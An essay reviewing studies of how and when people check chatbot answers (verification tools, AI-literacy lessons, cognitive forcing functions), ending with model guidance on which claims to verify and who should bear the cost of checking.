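In one experiment, many people checked either all of a chatbot's answers or none of them. The experiment, reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), had 199 people answer six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Each page had a web search button, and a browser extension recorded the sites people opened. Of the 199 people, 82 consulted at least one source other than an AI tool for every question, while 63 never consulted one.

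Whether a chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. People who trusted chatbots less were much more likely to consult other websites, and people were slightly more likely to do so when they thought a question would be hard for the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an attitude people already had before the task, but they measured it afterwards, so some people may have lost trust because they checked and found errors.

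People who checked the chatbot's answers with additional AI tools were more accurate overall, but those who visited additional ordinary websites were not. The extra AI tools helped significantly only when the chatbot was already right. When it was wrong, neither kind of source made a clear difference. A second chatbot may therefore be better at confirming a right answer than at exposing a wrong one, which is plausible because models often fail on the same questions.

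The finding about web searches probably doesn't apply to most everyday questions. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, such as which country has the most forest per person, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results. Someone checking a museum's opening hours can usually confirm them on its website. Still, the experiment is a reason to recommend a particular source instead of telling people to "search online".

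A tool built into the chatbot could make checking easier. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested one with 477 people, who each asked a health chatbot a question and got false information. One group could click a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, and a second had to click such a button before continuing. A third saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, and a fourth had no tool or warning.

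McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that nearly half of those who had a choice used the tool. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and the warning icon alone did not lower it. People who choose to click may already be more suspicious, so the tool's benefit to them is hard to measure. And because every answer was false, any loss of trust counted as an improvement. Researchers would have to include correct answers too to find out whether the tool helps people tell them from false ones.

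Relying on AI to check claims may also weaken people's own ability to check them over time. MIT News describes a study in which people who had used AI to verify facts became 15% worse at detecting fake news without it. People learned more from AI that asked questions than from AI that gave direct answers. A tool that shows the relevant passage for the user to compare with the claim might preserve more of their skill than one that displays a green tick.

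### Lessons about AI

The best evidence that people can learn to treat some questions differently from others comes from a trial in Australia. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) analysed responses from 592 ChatGPT users without a university education. One randomly chosen group watched an animation, under four minutes long, about using ChatGPT for health questions. Another saw seven images with the same messages, and a control group saw a poster about healthy eating.

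Everyone then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try). The questions were either lower-risk requests for general knowledge, such as "What is gout?", or higher-risk requests for personal advice, such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for gout.

| Material | Would ask higher-risk questions | Would ask lower-risk questions | Trust in ChatGPT (1 to 5) |
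|---|---|---|---|
| Animation | 2.42 | 3.94 | 2.58 |
| Images | 2.69 | 3.90 | 2.84 |
| Healthy-eating poster | 3.12 | 3.89 | 3.17 |

The animation reduced people's willingness to ask higher-risk questions by about 0.7 standard deviations but didn't change their willingness to ask lower-risk ones. Trust also fell, but the animation didn't make people more reluctant to use ChatGPT for everything, as a general warning might.

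However, participants answered straight after the lesson, and the images had included examples of questions to try or avoid, so some people may have been repeating what they had just seen. The trial also measured intentions, and Ayre and colleagues acknowledge that people may not act on them. Someone who decides not to ask ChatGPT about a symptom might see a doctor or do nothing.

The advice may also be out of date. Ayre and colleagues wrote it between November 2023 and May 2024, to suit what ChatGPT could do then. With a better model, "ask, but check with a pharmacist before you act" may be more useful than "don't ask", because the answer can help someone prepare to talk to the pharmacist.

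Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop in which French pupils aged 13 to 15 discussed faulty answers, predicted whether a prompt would work, and revised it when the answer fell short. Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot to solve science problems. Some of the suggested prompts left out essential information and so tended to produce poor answers.

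Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of these inadequate prompts, compared with 66.7% among pupils who hadn't attended. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. They accepted good prompts about as often as the others, and scored modestly higher on the problems.

Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to groups according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand. Of the 162 pupils who started, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 didn't finish it. The workshop improved how pupils questioned a chatbot, but questioning won't always reveal a confident error, and the workshop didn't teach them to verify facts in outside sources.

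By contrast, the high school seniors in Puppart and Aru's experiment only read a text, for about four minutes on average. They rejected 37% of ChatGPT's right answers, compared with 19% in the control group, and their overreliance did not clearly fall. The experiment had only 36 students, so these figures are imprecise. The two groups together rejected 69 wrong answers but solved the puzzle in only 22 of those cases, so doubting a wrong answer often didn't lead students to the right one.

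A short text can help people rely less on wrong advice. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment in which people did so after reading that an AI performed worse on data unlike its training data. That caution named a particular weakness, so people could tell when it applied.

### Making people think first

Designers can also add a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think about a problem before they can accept the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three: making people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, making them wait for it, and showing it only on request. The task was to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates.

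People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these features than when they saw only a suggestion and an explanation. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found a similar mismatch among 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. A feature called Assumptions reduced overreliance most without adding mental effort, but people thought another feature, WhatIf, was more helpful. Companies that choose the wording or design users like best may therefore choose a less effective one.

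A forced pause before every answer would soon annoy people, and it might make them reject more right answers. Students in Puppart and Aru's study accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they took longer to decide, but also fewer right ones. Forcing functions like this pause seem better suited to a few serious actions, such as sending a payment.

Practice with deliberate failures could prepare people without slowing them down later. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated life-support system with software that diagnosed the system's faults. The researchers told one group that the software could fail and let the other experience some failures during training. The group that experienced failures later checked the diagnoses more thoroughly, but still didn't check everything they should have.

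The comparison is especially relevant to blanket warnings because saying "AI can make mistakes" is roughly the same as telling people that a system can fail. But the experiment was small, and participants had a clear procedure for checking each diagnosis. A teacher could do the same by giving a class 20 chatbot answers, two of them wrong, along with the sources needed to find the errors. If half the answers were wrong, students might learn to distrust everything.

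### A model piece of guidance

An employer or school could replace "AI can make mistakes" with something like this:

1. Before you use an answer, ask what would happen if it were wrong. If you would soon notice and could easily put it right, you don't need to check.
2. Always check medicine doses, legal citations, quotations, and anything that commits money or that you can't undo.
3. Check the claim that your decision depends on, using a source other than a chatbot. For a medicine, read the leaflet or ask a pharmacist. For a legal case, open the judgment in a court database. For a date or price, use the organiser's or seller's own page.
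4. If you can't check a claim and couldn't undo the damage, don't act until you have asked someone qualified.
5. We wrote this in December 2026 for the chatbot we use now. We will revise it by June 2027, or sooner if we change models.

People save time mainly by not checking most answers. If someone gets 100 answers a week and only five need a five-minute check, they spend 25 minutes checking, compared with more than eight hours if they checked them all. An organisation should base its list of subjects to check on its own record of errors, since a chatbot may be unreliable on the organisation's refund rules but reliable on grammar.

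Most mistakes in a recipe do little harm and are easy to notice. If a chatbot suggests too much salt in a soup, the cook can taste it and add water. But the cook should check the processing time for home-bottled green beans, because a mistake can cause botulism and the toxin may have no taste or smell. They should also check the ingredients if a guest has an allergy. Advice based only on subject would treat all three questions the same way, because they are all about cooking.

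A drug dose needs checking because the harm may be permanent and the check is quick. The leaflet gives the usual range, and a pharmacist can ask about kidney disease or other medicines. But checking the figures is not always enough. In Bowen Wan's case, the alleged plan for stopping an epilepsy drug was slower than the minimum on the label, so checking the schedule might have reassured her. The advice should be to speak to the prescriber before starting, stopping or changing a medicine, however plausible the figures look.

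It is easy to check whether a cited legal case exists. In 2023, lawyers filed a court brief citing six nonexistent cases that ChatGPT had invented, as Ibrahim and colleagues note in their paper on overreliance. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. A search of a court database would have shown within minutes that the cases didn't exist. Checking that a real case supports the argument and that no later court has overturned it takes longer, because the lawyer has to read the judgment and look up its later history.

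The evidence for each part of the guidance varies:

| Part of the guidance | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by stakes | Ayre and colleagues changed which health questions people intended to ask | Tested for intentions, not behaviour |
| Sort by subject | A caution about unfamiliar data reduced overreliance | Partly tested |
| Consider whether the claim is checkable | A reminder helped with logic questions but not with jars of beans | Inferred |
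| Use a named source | Lateral reading lessons improved judgements of online information | Tested on online information, inferred for chatbots |
| Set a date for revision | Error rates change between models | Inferred |

No trial appears to have tested such guidance as a whole. People may stop noticing it if it is shown under every answer, so it probably belongs in user training and beside the tasks on the list.

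The revision date is the easiest part to leave out, but guidance can go out of date quickly. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that earlier chatbots got wrong, but found that newer models could answer most of them. A revision might also make the advice stricter, since a newer model can make more errors than its predecessor, as GPT-5.1 did.

### Who should do the checking

One objection to all this advice is that it makes users responsible for a product's faults. Companies know far more about their models' errors than users do, and one improvement to a model can protect all its users. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people have limited time and attention, so they may accept an answer without checking it properly when a task demands too much. Kelley and colleagues recommend giving users advice on how to check, but are also "cautious of putting too much burden on users".

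The people who never check strengthen this objection. Almost a third of the participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment did not consult any ordinary website, although every page had a search button. Better advice might persuade some of them to check, but the rest would still depend on the chatbot being right. Guidance could even widen the gap between careful and careless users if mainly careful people read it.

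The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For invented legal citations, that is usually the company providing the AI, whose software can look up each case before showing the answer. If 50,000 lawyers each check ten citations a week, at a minute per citation, they spend more than 8,000 hours a week on work a computer could do. The lawyer is still better placed to judge whether a case helps the client.

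The same test has mixed results for medicines. A company can compare a dose with the normal range and refuse to give one far outside it. But it won't know about a user's kidney disease unless the user mentions it, and a pharmacist may be the first person to ask. Similarly, only the cook knows who will eat the food made from a recipe.

An employer can easily write a policy of checking every response, then blame the employee when something goes wrong. To get real checks, employers and schools have to allow time for them, pay for the databases people need, and test whether the checks find errors. They can also assign a second person to the few decisions that could do serious harm.

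If companies take over more of the checking, users may assume that someone has verified everything. A company that checks citations but not the arguments built on them should therefore tell lawyers so.
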